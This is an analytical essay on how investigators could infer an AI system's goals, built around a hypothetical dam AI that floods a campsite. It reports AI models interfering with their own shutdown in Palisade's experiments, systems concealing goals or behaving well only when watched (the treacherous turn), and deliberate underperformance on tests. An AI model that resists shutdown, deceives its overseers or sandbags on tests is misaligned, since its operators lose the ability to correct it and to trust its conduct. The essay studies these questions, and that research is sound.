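Suppose the system running the dam is noisily rational with β = 0.1 per MWh and gives campers a weight of 8 MWh. A release that gains 100 MWh is worth 92 MWh to it, and it floods the campsite in 99.99 per cent of runs. Now suppose the gates jam shut in one run out of a hundred, for reasons unconnected with campers, so that the campsite floods in about 99 per cent of runs. An observer who doesn't know about the jams will read them as hesitation and infer a weight of about 54 MWh. A change of about one percentage point in the flooding rate has made the system's concern for campers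 appear nearly seven times as large as it is.

### Whether everything maximises something

Another argument is meant to show that a capable AI must have a goal, without identifying the goal. Yudkowsky has argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", because inconsistent preferences waste resources. If a system would give up 1 MWh to swap plan A for plan B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A, it ends up with the plan it started with and 3 MWh less electricity. A system that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One might conclude from this that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue a goal, and that the goal will be dangerous if it leaves people out.

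Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

The first premise is easy to prove. For any system, let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

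U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any system gets the highest possible score on a utility function that values exactly what that system does. Such a function is essentially the reward for following a policy π in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function that values exactly those twitches. Similarly, a float valve maximises one that values opening at a set water level.

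Even writers who think Shah left something out accept his basic point. The comment on his argument calls it technically sound. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he made it out to be. Its author later lost confidence in two of the paper's definitions but stood by the main conclusion.

One reply is to restrict what a utility function may depend on. If the function can include only the electricity produced and the condition of the valley, not the system's own movements, the twitching creature no longer counts as pursuing its twitches. Defenders of the coherence argument add that training supplies such a restriction. Developers who grade a system on its results penalise it for going round in circles, so training tends to produce systems that steer towards results. AI Impacts likewise argues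 that a force pushes systems towards having goals.

Shah agrees that people may well build goal-directed AI, but he argues that this conclusion rests on facts about how people build it, which the theorems about consistency don't supply. Such facts help in the case of the dam, because the developers know that they trained the system on each day's total electricity. This gives them a reason to expect a goal connected with electricity and no reason to expect an attachment to particular gate movements. That reason comes from the training records, and the investigators wouldn't find it in the logs of the flood.

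### Goals that earn their place by predicting

Another reply is to accept that every system fits some goal and ask whether assuming one is useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* quotes him as saying that it means interpreting an entity's behaviour "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he counts any object as an intentional system if assuming that it will behave rationally is useful for predicting it, whether or not it "really" has beliefs.

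*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that we could take the intentional stance towards a hammer, but it would tell us nothing new, because knowing what a hammer is designed for already explains how it works. The float valve is similar, since "it opens when the water reaches the mark" predicts everything it does. The essay argues that language models are different, and that neither their design nor their physical make-up gives the best framework for dealing with them.

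The same standard applies to the dam system. Suppose that after a storm wrecks one turbine, the system reroutes the water through a channel it has never used and gets nearly as much electricity as before. An observer who assumed that it wanted electricity could have predicted this without knowing about the channel, but one who relied on a list of its past habits could not have. The comment on Shah's argument makes a similar point, that what matters is whether modelling a system as a maximiser is a good idea.

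Requiring a goal to predict behaviour answers the objection that any behaviour maximises something. A utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does can't predict anything until the observer already knows what the system will do. But this requirement doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the anti-rational planner would reroute the water too. Dennett can reply that if two descriptions always give the same predictions, there may be nothing further to discover. That may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether the campsite will flood again.

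An agent's behaviour is harder to predict in situations unlike any the observer has seen. A reply in the discussion of *Grokking the intentional stance* says that a model of an agent will carry over to new situations only if it resembles what produces the agent's behaviour. To build such a model, the observer has to make further assumptions about how the agent works inside. "It wants electricity" and "it wants electricity but would never knowingly drown anyone" make the same predictions for a winter when the campsite is empty, so a long record of success in winter gives no reason to prefer either one for summer.

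### Looking inside the system

Some developers try to make the goal easier to inspect by putting it in a separate model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose training a reward model on users' feedback to judge how good results are, and then training an agent to score well on its judgements. They argue that this separates the agent's objective from its behaviour, because anyone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is optimising for.

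Examining the reward model would settle what an agent wants if the agent consulted that model every time it chose an action. An agent that was merely trained on the model's scores may have learned something else, as the CoinRun network did. In that case, the reward model shows what training favoured, and investigators still have to examine the agent.

Suppose an AI that controls a dam releases water and floods a valley where twelve people are camping. Investigators then find where the system stores its estimate of how many people are in the valley. If the estimate was zero that evening, the system may have cared about campers but wrongly believed there were none. If it was twelve, the investigators could change it to zero or two hundred and see whether the system still opened the gates at the same time. If no change to the estimate made a difference, the system knew about the campers but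 its choice didn't depend on them. If a higher number delayed the release, the system gave the campers some weight, but not enough for twelve of them to change its decision.

The system would behave the same way on the evening of the flood in all these cases, so examining its internals can add evidence. Investigators would still need assumptions, because they would have to infer whether a pattern in the system's parameters is an estimate of people at all, and check that inference by varying what the system sees.

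Inspecting the machine does not rule out an anti-rational planner, which picks whatever it scores lowest. A machine that scores the full release at 100 and picks the highest score makes the same choice as one that scores it at −100 and picks the lowest, so an inspector has to decide which score represents what the system wants. The usual convention that a system wants whatever it steers towards is sensible, but it is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, not something the inspector finds in the machine.

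### What a bad outcome can establish

An outcome contains even less information than behaviour. "The campsite flooded" leaves out what the system knew, what else it could have done and how it would have acted on other evenings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone.

The word "misaligned" is ambiguous. Some people call a system misaligned when it departs from a specified target, such as its developers' intentions, whether or not any harm results. Others call it misaligned because it caused harm. Intentions are also hard to pin down, because nobody can observe them directly. An intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader aim, an expected consequence or a result the user would have approved of. Unless people settle which one counts before they know the outcome, they can describe almost any harm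 afterwards as "unintended". They could then attribute every failure to misalignment, and no evidence could count against that explanation.

Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance. He compares this to the law of negligence, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. He also imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have considered the AI aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, anyone judging by consequences alone would have to call the AI misaligned, though nothing about it had changed.

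Suppose a system that controls a dam releases water on two evenings, with identical information and reasoning, and a family has pitched a tent downstream on only one of them. The release is disastrous that evening and goes unnoticed on the other, but the system is equally well or badly aligned on both. A careful system might also flood the campsite because its sensor is broken, while a reckless one might release water all summer without happening to hurt anyone.

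Outcomes can still be evidence. If floods happen far more often when the campsite is full than a careful system's faults would explain, that counts against the system. The Transformer example is also unusually favourable to Großmann, because the harm comes decades later and nobody could have foreseen it. The river, however, rises within minutes, and anyone who knows the flow rate and the campsite's position can predict the flood.

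Fixing the target in advance is difficult because the target has to include more than written instructions. The company never mentioned campers, so the dam system didn't depart from its written instructions, but the managers would have forbidden the flood at once if anyone had asked them. The comparison with negligence suggests a better standard, because the law doesn't require anyone to have written down every danger beforehand. The company could find people who haven't heard about the flood, give them the information available at six o'clock that evening, and ask them whether the system should release the water. Their answer wouldn't depend on hindsight, and it would cover things that nobody had thought to specify.

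Großmann doubts that human values are stable or widely shared enough to give AI a single target. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, but he replies that people would then have to agree on what makes the process fair. This is a serious problem for contested questions, but hardly a problem for the question of whether to drown campers for 100 MWh of energy.

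With such a standard, investigators could use the logs to show that the release went against what the company wanted, without inferring a goal. That would be enough for misalignment as Leike and colleagues define it, because in their definition an aligned system behaves as its user intends. To tell misalignment from a mistake, the investigators would also need evidence that the system knew the company didn't want the release.

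## What silence and absence can show

The dam system's logs are the investigators' best evidence of what information it had, and they contain no reference to campers. One investigator takes the omission as a sign that the system gave people no weight, but her colleague points out that fish are missing from the logs too.

### Three silences

There are three silences at the dam, and they are evidence about different things.

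The company's specification doesn't mention people, which is evidence about what the managers wanted and foresaw. The system's behaviour didn't involve people, since it never opened the booking calendar, sounded a siren or asked an operator whether anyone was camping. Its reasoning didn't refer to people either. The dam system's planning notes are a short version of a chain of thought, the text that many language models produce while reasoning before they act or answer.

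Each silence can occur without the others. In the spa experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the user's instruction didn't mention Mei's health, but agents often wrote down the danger, then disregarded her and made the harmful booking. A dam system with a habit of limiting the flow would protect the campers without ever writing about them.

Silence in an AI's written reasoning is particularly hard to interpret, because the text may leave out whatever drove the action. The dam system may have had no information about the campers, or it may have used that information without writing it down. The same doubt applies to the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, whose written reasoning apparently never mentioned alerting people.

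### How much an absence is worth

An absence is evidence against a hypothesis only so far as the hypothesis gave us reason to expect a presence. If a caring system would have mentioned the campers, silence counts against the idea that this system cares. If a caring system would have had no occasion to mention them, silence counts for nothing. In symbols,

P(indifferent | silent) / P(caring | silent) = [P(indifferent) / P(caring)] × [P(silent | indifferent) / P(silent | caring)].

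The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the system is indifferent once we know it was silent, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before we knew that. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence from an indifferent system divided by the probability of silence from a caring one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses this rule to explain why silence is sometimes damning and sometimes worthless. Its example of worthless silence is from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. Nobody would have seen the teapot whether or not it existed, so not having seen it gives us no reason to change our minds.

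Suppose the investigators think, before reading the logs, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the dam system is indifferent to people and an 80 per cent chance that it cares about them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The effect of finding no mention of people depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | An indifferent system is silent | A caring system is silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of indifference after silence |
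|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task hardly touches people | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| People are plainly at risk | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| The company told the system to log technical facts only | 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 20% |

The log is blank in all three cases. That silence is almost no evidence of indifference if the system was scheduling repairs to a turbine in January, but it makes indifference much more likely than not if the system had live video of tents beside the river.

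The 90 per cent figure needs as much scrutiny as the others. If a flood would lead the operators to switch the system off, even an indifferent system has a strong reason to check for campers, and it might be silent only 10 per cent of the time. If a caring system would be silent 5 per cent of the time, the ratio falls from 18 to 2, and the chance of indifference rises only to 33 per cent. Silence would then be unlikely under either hypothesis, which is a reason to check whether the logging software was working.

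A system may also be silent about the campers because it didn't know they were there. Suppose there is an even chance that nothing the system received gave any sign of them, in which case it would be silent whatever its attitude to them. The caring system in the second row of the table would then be silent in 52.5 per cent of cases and the indifferent one in 95 per cent, so silence would raise the chance of indifference to 31 per cent instead of 82. The investigators should therefore find out what information the system had before they infer anything from the notes.

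In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the remote past argue from absence even though they seldom have a high expectation of finding what they look for. According to Brewer, they do this because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses.

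The odds rule can handle part of this, because it doesn't require the missing evidence to have been likely. Suppose a caring system would mention people in only one log out of ten, and an indifferent system never would. One log that doesn't mention people raises the chance of indifference from 20 per cent to about 22. Twenty such logs raise it to 67 per cent, provided that each gave the system a new opportunity to mention people. If the system fills in a form that has no space for remarks, the twentieth log adds no evidence beyond the first. Brewer's account suggests testing the related hypotheses next, which here concern the form, the sensors and the calendar.

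### A reward that never mentions lava

The gap in the company's specification is evidence about the managers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for interpreting such gaps. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot, Rob, to travel to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then comes to lava, which Alice never thought about, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into it.

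Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that Rob should treat the reward Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and not as the definition of it. The inference goes as follows:

1. Rob starts with a set of rewards that Alice might really have in mind. Each one, *w*, is a list of weights for features such as distance, grass and lava.
2. It works out how it would behave in the environment Alice designed for if it followed the reward she wrote. The totals for each feature make up another list, φ, which might be eight steps, one square of grass and no lava.
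3. It calculates how good that behaviour would be according to each candidate, which is *w*·φ (each weight times the matching total, all added together). Rob assumes that Alice is a fairly good designer, so the better the behaviour by a candidate's standards, the more likely that candidate is to be the true one.
4. It compares this result with what Alice could have achieved by writing other rewards. The comparison, Z(*w*), prevents a candidate from gaining just because it gives high marks to everything.
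5. It updates the probability of each candidate:

P(*w* | written reward) ∝ P(*w*) × e^(β *w*·φ) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the candidate's probability beforehand, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good a designer Rob thinks Alice is.

Suppose two candidates differ only over lava, with one deducting 100 points for each square of it and the other adding 100. The environment Alice designed for contains no lava, so the total for lava is zero whatever reward she writes. The two candidates therefore have the same *w*·φ and the same Z(*w*). This gives Alice's failure to mention lava a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so it doesn't show that she accepts lava.

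The omission would be informative if that environment had contained lava. If Alice's reward had then sent Rob through it, the first candidate would have lost probability, because that behaviour would have been terrible by its standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand the remark that some of the apples are red. Listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. But we can't infer anything from what someone left unsaid if the subject never came up.

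Rob's uncertainty about Alice's view of lava helps only if Rob takes it into account when planning. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point. The direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and the way round takes ten. If the two candidates are equally likely, their lava weights average out to zero, so the direct route scores −6 on average and the way round −10. A robot that chose the route with the best average would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose lowest score under any candidate is highest. The direct route's lowest score is −206 and the way round's is −10, so Rob goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, describes the robot as choosing actions whose reward varies little from one candidate to another.

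Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that used the method had to base their inferences on the program's classifications.

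The robot's caution also makes it avoid good things that Alice didn't foresee, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers further questions. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. They model a designer's mistakes as random, but a company that habitually forgot about people outside it would make the same mistake every time.

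The dam's developers simulated only winter days, so a penalty for drowning campers would not have changed behaviour in training. Its omission therefore gives the investigators no reason to think that the managers accepted drownings. They would have a reason if the simulation had included summer days and reported the number of flooded tents, and the managers had read the reports and left the reward unchanged.

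None of this shows how the trained system regards campers. Rob makes allowances for Alice's oversight because its designers programmed it to, but the dam's developers didn't program their system that way. A language model that reads an instruction can more easily infer what the instruction's author would have added, but investigators would need evidence that it did so.

### A vase that nobody has broken

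An absence can also reveal what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, also called Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around that room herself, though, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

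The method works by simulating the past:

1. The robot assumes that Alice was acting in the room for some number of steps, *T*, before it arrived.
2. For each reward θ that Alice might have been pursuing, the robot works out how she would probably have acted, on the assumption that she is noisily rational.
3. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the possible pasts that end in the room as it is now, *s*₀:

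P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

4. It looks for the θ that makes the present state of the room most probable, allowing for how plausible each θ was to begin with.
5. It adds the result to the reward Alice specified, with a number λ setting how much the specified reward counts:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

In the simulated room, this procedure gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked round the vase to reach the door.

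Shah and colleagues point out that the longer a vase has gone unbroken, the stronger the evidence that Alice cared about it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose she would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking the vase on any given day if she didn't care about it, and a 1 per cent chance if she did. The vase would then be about twice as likely to survive one day if she cared, and more than 900 times as likely to survive ten days.

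If the vase stands somewhere Alice never goes, it will survive whether she cares about it or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many days have passed. Shah and colleagues tested such a case, with the vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's. The algorithm gave the vase almost no weight, so the robot broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the algorithm where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

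Shah and colleagues compared the method with penalising a robot for changing anything, which is similar to holding the rest of the world still. In a room with a moving toy train, the penalised robot immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that simulated the past left the train intact and gave no weight to its position. In another test, the specified reward was zero everywhere, but the robot found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure that this is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

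These rooms were small grids. The researchers chose the relevant features by hand, and the robot knew exactly how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) presents a successor that samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the present, but it concedes that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about the reward. Shah and colleagues mention another limit. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so a robot looking for signs of human effort would miss this preference.

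Suppose the dam's operators could have made money by running the turbines at full flow on any summer evening in the past twenty years, but never did so when the campsite was occupied. Anyone could infer from the records that they wanted the campers safe, even though nobody had written it down. But if the turbines couldn't have flooded the campsite until the company installed larger ones this spring, the twenty dry summers, like the vase in the corner, aren't evidence of what the operators wanted.

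Although nobody told the system about campers, it may still have had information about what people wanted. If it had the operating records and used them well for other purposes, such as forecasting demand, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation of the flood. Still, the system may never have inferred from the records what people wanted.

### Silence as a strategy

A system may also keep quiet, or behave well, because of the effect this has on the people watching. Bostrom described the most serious version in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the "treacherous turn". An AI whose goals conflict with people's has an instrumental reason to cooperate while they can still switch it off or change it. Once it is too strong for them to stop, that reason disappears and it begins to act openly on its own goals. People should therefore expect years of good conduct both from such an AI and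 from one that cared about them.

A system that expects people to read its notes has a similar reason to leave out anything that would make them intervene. But blank notes are at least as likely to come from a system that was hiding nothing, since a skilled deceiver in control of a dam would do better to write a reassuring line about having checked the campsite.

Silence in answer to a question can be more revealing. Young and colleagues model a speaker who wants the audience to believe a claim but is also under pressure to be accurate. The speaker makes the claim if it is true. If it is false, the speaker says nothing when lying is risky and lies when there is little risk. In one of their studies, 325 British adults read about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had made the country richer. They tended to conclude that the reforms hadn't. They were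 more confident of this when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when the question came up in a parliament where lying was illegal. Across eight versions of the story, the model's predictions accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the average answers.

That is evidence of how people interpret silence, and they may be wrong to interpret an AI's silence the same way. Suppose the investigators ask the dam system whether it knew about the campers and get no answer. The silence is damning only if the system would have said no if it hadn't known, and wouldn't have said no if it had. A system willing to lie would deny knowing. And a system trained not to discuss legal liability may decline to answer whether it knew or not.

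A model's good conduct under observation is also weaker evidence of its goals when the model can recognise that it is being observed, and Bengio and colleagues report that such recognition is becoming more common. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues examined whether models from early 2025 and before could evade oversight. They judged that these models were not yet capable of causing severe harm by evading it, but developers have since released far more capable ones.

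Recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently in it, and behaving differently need not be a sign of bad intentions. The possibility is enough to limit what tests can show, however. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that the dam system is indifferent. Half of that probability belongs to systems that recognise every test and always behave well in them. The other half belongs to systems that never recognise a test and spare the campers in only 30 per cent of them. A caring system always spares them. (These figures are also invented.)

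| Hypothesis | Before testing | After one good result | After many good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent and doesn't recognise tests | 10% | 3.2% | close to 0% |
| Indifferent, recognises tests and behaves well in them | 10% | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| Caring | 80% | 86.0% | 88.9% |

The chance of indifference can't fall below 11.1 per cent here, however many tests the investigators run, because some indifferent systems could recognise a test. If none could, enough good results would bring that chance close to zero.

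### Whether anyone can test for concealment

In 1942, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans on the West Coast. There had been no sabotage. Warren called this the "most ominous sign" and said it convinced him that an attack was coming, timed like the one on Pearl Harbor.

Sabotage would surely have increased his suspicion that saboteurs existed, so its absence should have reduced it. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise it, another must lower it. Anyone who would treat a simulated flood as evidence of indifference must therefore treat a dry campsite as at least slight evidence against it. In the table, the total probability of indifference falls from 20 per cent to 11.1 per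 cent.

A defender of Warren could reply that he was comparing organised saboteurs with disorganised ones, who would probably have done something already, so the calm made organised ones more likely by comparison. In the table, the chance of a concealing system likewise rises slightly, from 10 to 11.1 per cent. But the chance of a caring system rises in the same proportion, so caring remains eight times as probable as concealment after the tests. Good behaviour under observation can rule out openly indifferent systems, but it can't distinguish caring systems from concealing ones.

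The investigators need situations in which a concealing system and a caring one would act differently. Concealment depends on who the system believes is watching, so the investigators could recreate the same evening twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without them. A system that cared about campers, and believed they were real in both versions, should spare them both times. A system that behaved well only for observers should treat them worse when it believed no one was watching. It is hard to make the signs of a test obvious while keeping the campers believable, and a concealing system that recognised both versions as tests would behave well in both.

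Concealment may also leave traces, such as altered records or a false account of what happened. Investigators can search for them, as some did when they looked for cover-ups by the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. If a search finds nothing, concealment becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to catch a concealing system. Suppose it would find traces in 60 per cent of concealing systems and never in caring ones. Finding nothing then lowers the chance of concealment from 11.1 per cent to 4.8 per cent. If the search would catch only 5 per cent of concealing systems, finding nothing lowers the chance to 10.6 per cent.

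Investigators can also test a system's ability to conceal its goals. A system that can't tell when people are watching, or can't keep a false story consistent, can't sustain much concealment, so its good conduct is better evidence of its goals. But a system capable of concealment might also do badly on these tests on purpose.

Looking inside the system would avoid some of these problems. The investigators might find where the system represents that it is being tested, change that representation, and see whether it still spares the campers. But they may not find any single part that corresponds to an intention to deceive, because the intention could lie in how many parts work together.

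A system might conceal its goals so well that nobody could tell it apart beforehand from one that cares about people. Observing its conduct until then can't refute this hypothesis, just as observation couldn't refute Russell's claim about a teapot too small for telescopes to see. The hypothesis does predict different behavior once nobody can stop the system, but waiting for that would be a poor way to test it. Anyone who thinks such a system is likely needs other grounds, such as how developers trained it and how often similar training has produced systems that behave well only when watched. Others can dispute those grounds, but neither they nor the developers can settle the matter by pointing to the system's good record.

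## The dispute over models that blocked their own shutdown

The indifferent dam system had a reason to disconnect its operators' switch, because staying on let it produce more electricity. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, put real language models in a similar position. Some interfered with their own shutdown, even after the researchers told them to allow it. A team at Google DeepMind then argued that unclear instructions were the cause, and both groups tested this explanation by rewording the instructions.

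### Palisade's experiment

The experiment gives a language model control of a computer and a list of simple maths problems. It goes as follows:

1. The model uses a command to fetch each problem and has to hand in all its answers at the end.
2. After a few problems, a message warns it that fetching the next one will shut down the machine.
3. The model can fetch the next problem anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

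In many versions of the experiment, the researchers also tell the model beforehand to allow the shutdown. They count a run as "resistance" if the model successfully interferes, so the word describes what happened without implying a motive.

OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. When nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad's summary of the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt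 it.

Adding an instruction to the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad and News Ghana give these rates for Grok 4:

| What the researchers told Grok 4 about shutdown | Resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing beforehand | 92.6% |
| To allow it (in the user's message) | 72% |
| To allow it even if that interfered with the task | 67% |
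| To give it priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| To allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

As the last row shows, Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. They call this surprising. Instructions in the system prompt are supposed to carry more authority, so moving the instruction there should have reduced resistance.

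Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen, and that most of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair when the instruction is in the user's message, but o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, still resisted in 23.4 per cent of Palisade's runs when the instruction was in the system prompt. Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models never resisted in Palisade's first experiments, with or without the instruction.

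Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one harmless task. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later test on another task, in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room containing a large shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but didn't end it.

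### The reanalysis at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from the company's interpretability team. They built a close copy of Palisade's first experiment and ran it mainly on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the model's reasoning, then changed the instructions to test their interpretation of it.

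Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A run counted as compliance only if the model fetched the next problem immediately after the shutdown message. These are the results for Gemini, each from 1,000 runs:

| What the researchers told Gemini | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
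| That allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to allow it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after the machine was wiped | 100% |
| To solve the problems, with a request to shut down only after it had handed in the answers | 100% |

In many of the runs outside the 7 per cent in the first row, Gemini tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which a careful employee might do before a power cut. The other 93 per cent therefore shouldn't all be counted as resistance.

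When Gemini received the advance warning but didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing its main task or at least not losing its progress. The reasoning also often included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had Gemini classify its own reasoning and checked a sample by hand. This doubt appeared in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without the advance warning and 89 per cent of those with it.

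These percentages support their explanation better together than separately. Without the warning, there were about 930 non-compliant runs, and Gemini showed no suspicion of a puzzle in about 620 of them. With the warning, there were about 160, and it showed no suspicion in only about 18. The warning therefore removed nearly all the non-compliance in runs where Gemini showed no suspicion. It would help to know how often Gemini suspected a puzzle and still complied, because the suspicion would explain little if it were equally common in compliant runs.

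With the wording that gave shutdown priority, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Both complied in every run when the request came after they had finished. A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated part of the comparison on o4-mini, using Palisade's code and measure. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and finding none in 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

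Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions and a conflict between two things the user had asked for. They see it more as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of a model pursuing its own agenda. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they argue that small changes in wording affect the results too much for this experiment to reveal one.

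### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Palisade first answered that resistance had continued in its own trials under very explicit instructions. Google DeepMind tested some of Palisade's wording and confirmed that it was less effective than the wording Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written. In some runs counted as resistance, Gemini had issued no command in an attempt to accept the shutdown, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told it to keep fetching problems. Because their wording changed both the priority given to shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

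Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, also replied in *All Compute Is Food*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said Palisade had tried Google DeepMind's exact prompts and some models still resisted, though he gave no figures at that point. Rajamanoharan and Nanda hadn't reported results for Grok 4, the model that resisted most often in Palisade's trials, so the two sets of results are compatible. Google DeepMind's wording may be enough to stop Gemini, o3 and o4-mini from resisting, but not every model.

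Another objection is that the earlier instructions were hardly ambiguous. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, a commenter compared them to telling someone to take a maths quiz and to let go of the pen if anybody tries to take it. A person with those instructions wouldn't hide the pen. One of the investigators replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key to the next door will end the game early, players may assume that getting round the announcement is part of the game. The problems are trivially easy for the model, and the shutdown warning is sudden and dramatic, so the model may look for a harder puzzle behind them.

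The escape room comparison fits Gemini's reasoning well. But Palisade also tried harder maths problems and found they made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models were looking for a real puzzle because the official one was too easy. The comparison also doesn't fully answer the objection, because the user had told the model what to do if the message came. A model that disregards that instruction because of a guess about the "real" test gives its guess more weight than the user's words.

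Grok 4's results are harder to explain by ambiguity. It was told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, which settles what to do about the unfinished problems, yet it resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The sentence giving this instruction priority over every other one lowered the rate to 2 per cent, but it added little information about what the user wanted. It mainly added force, although it may also have convinced the model that the shutdown wasn't part of a game. The rise to 97 per cent when the instruction moved to the system prompt is also hard to explain by conflicting instructions alone, because the move should have made it clearer which one came first.

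### A third explanation

Much of the press presented the results as a choice between survival and obedience. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that models might be developing a "survival drive". Ladish complains that the reanalysis also considered too few hypotheses, because it compared only a survival drive and confusion over conflicting instructions. Palisade's own leading hypothesis was that the models had a drive to complete tasks that was strong enough to override some instructions. Ladish agrees with Nanda that the models probably weren't afraid of dying, and calls this a good clarification.

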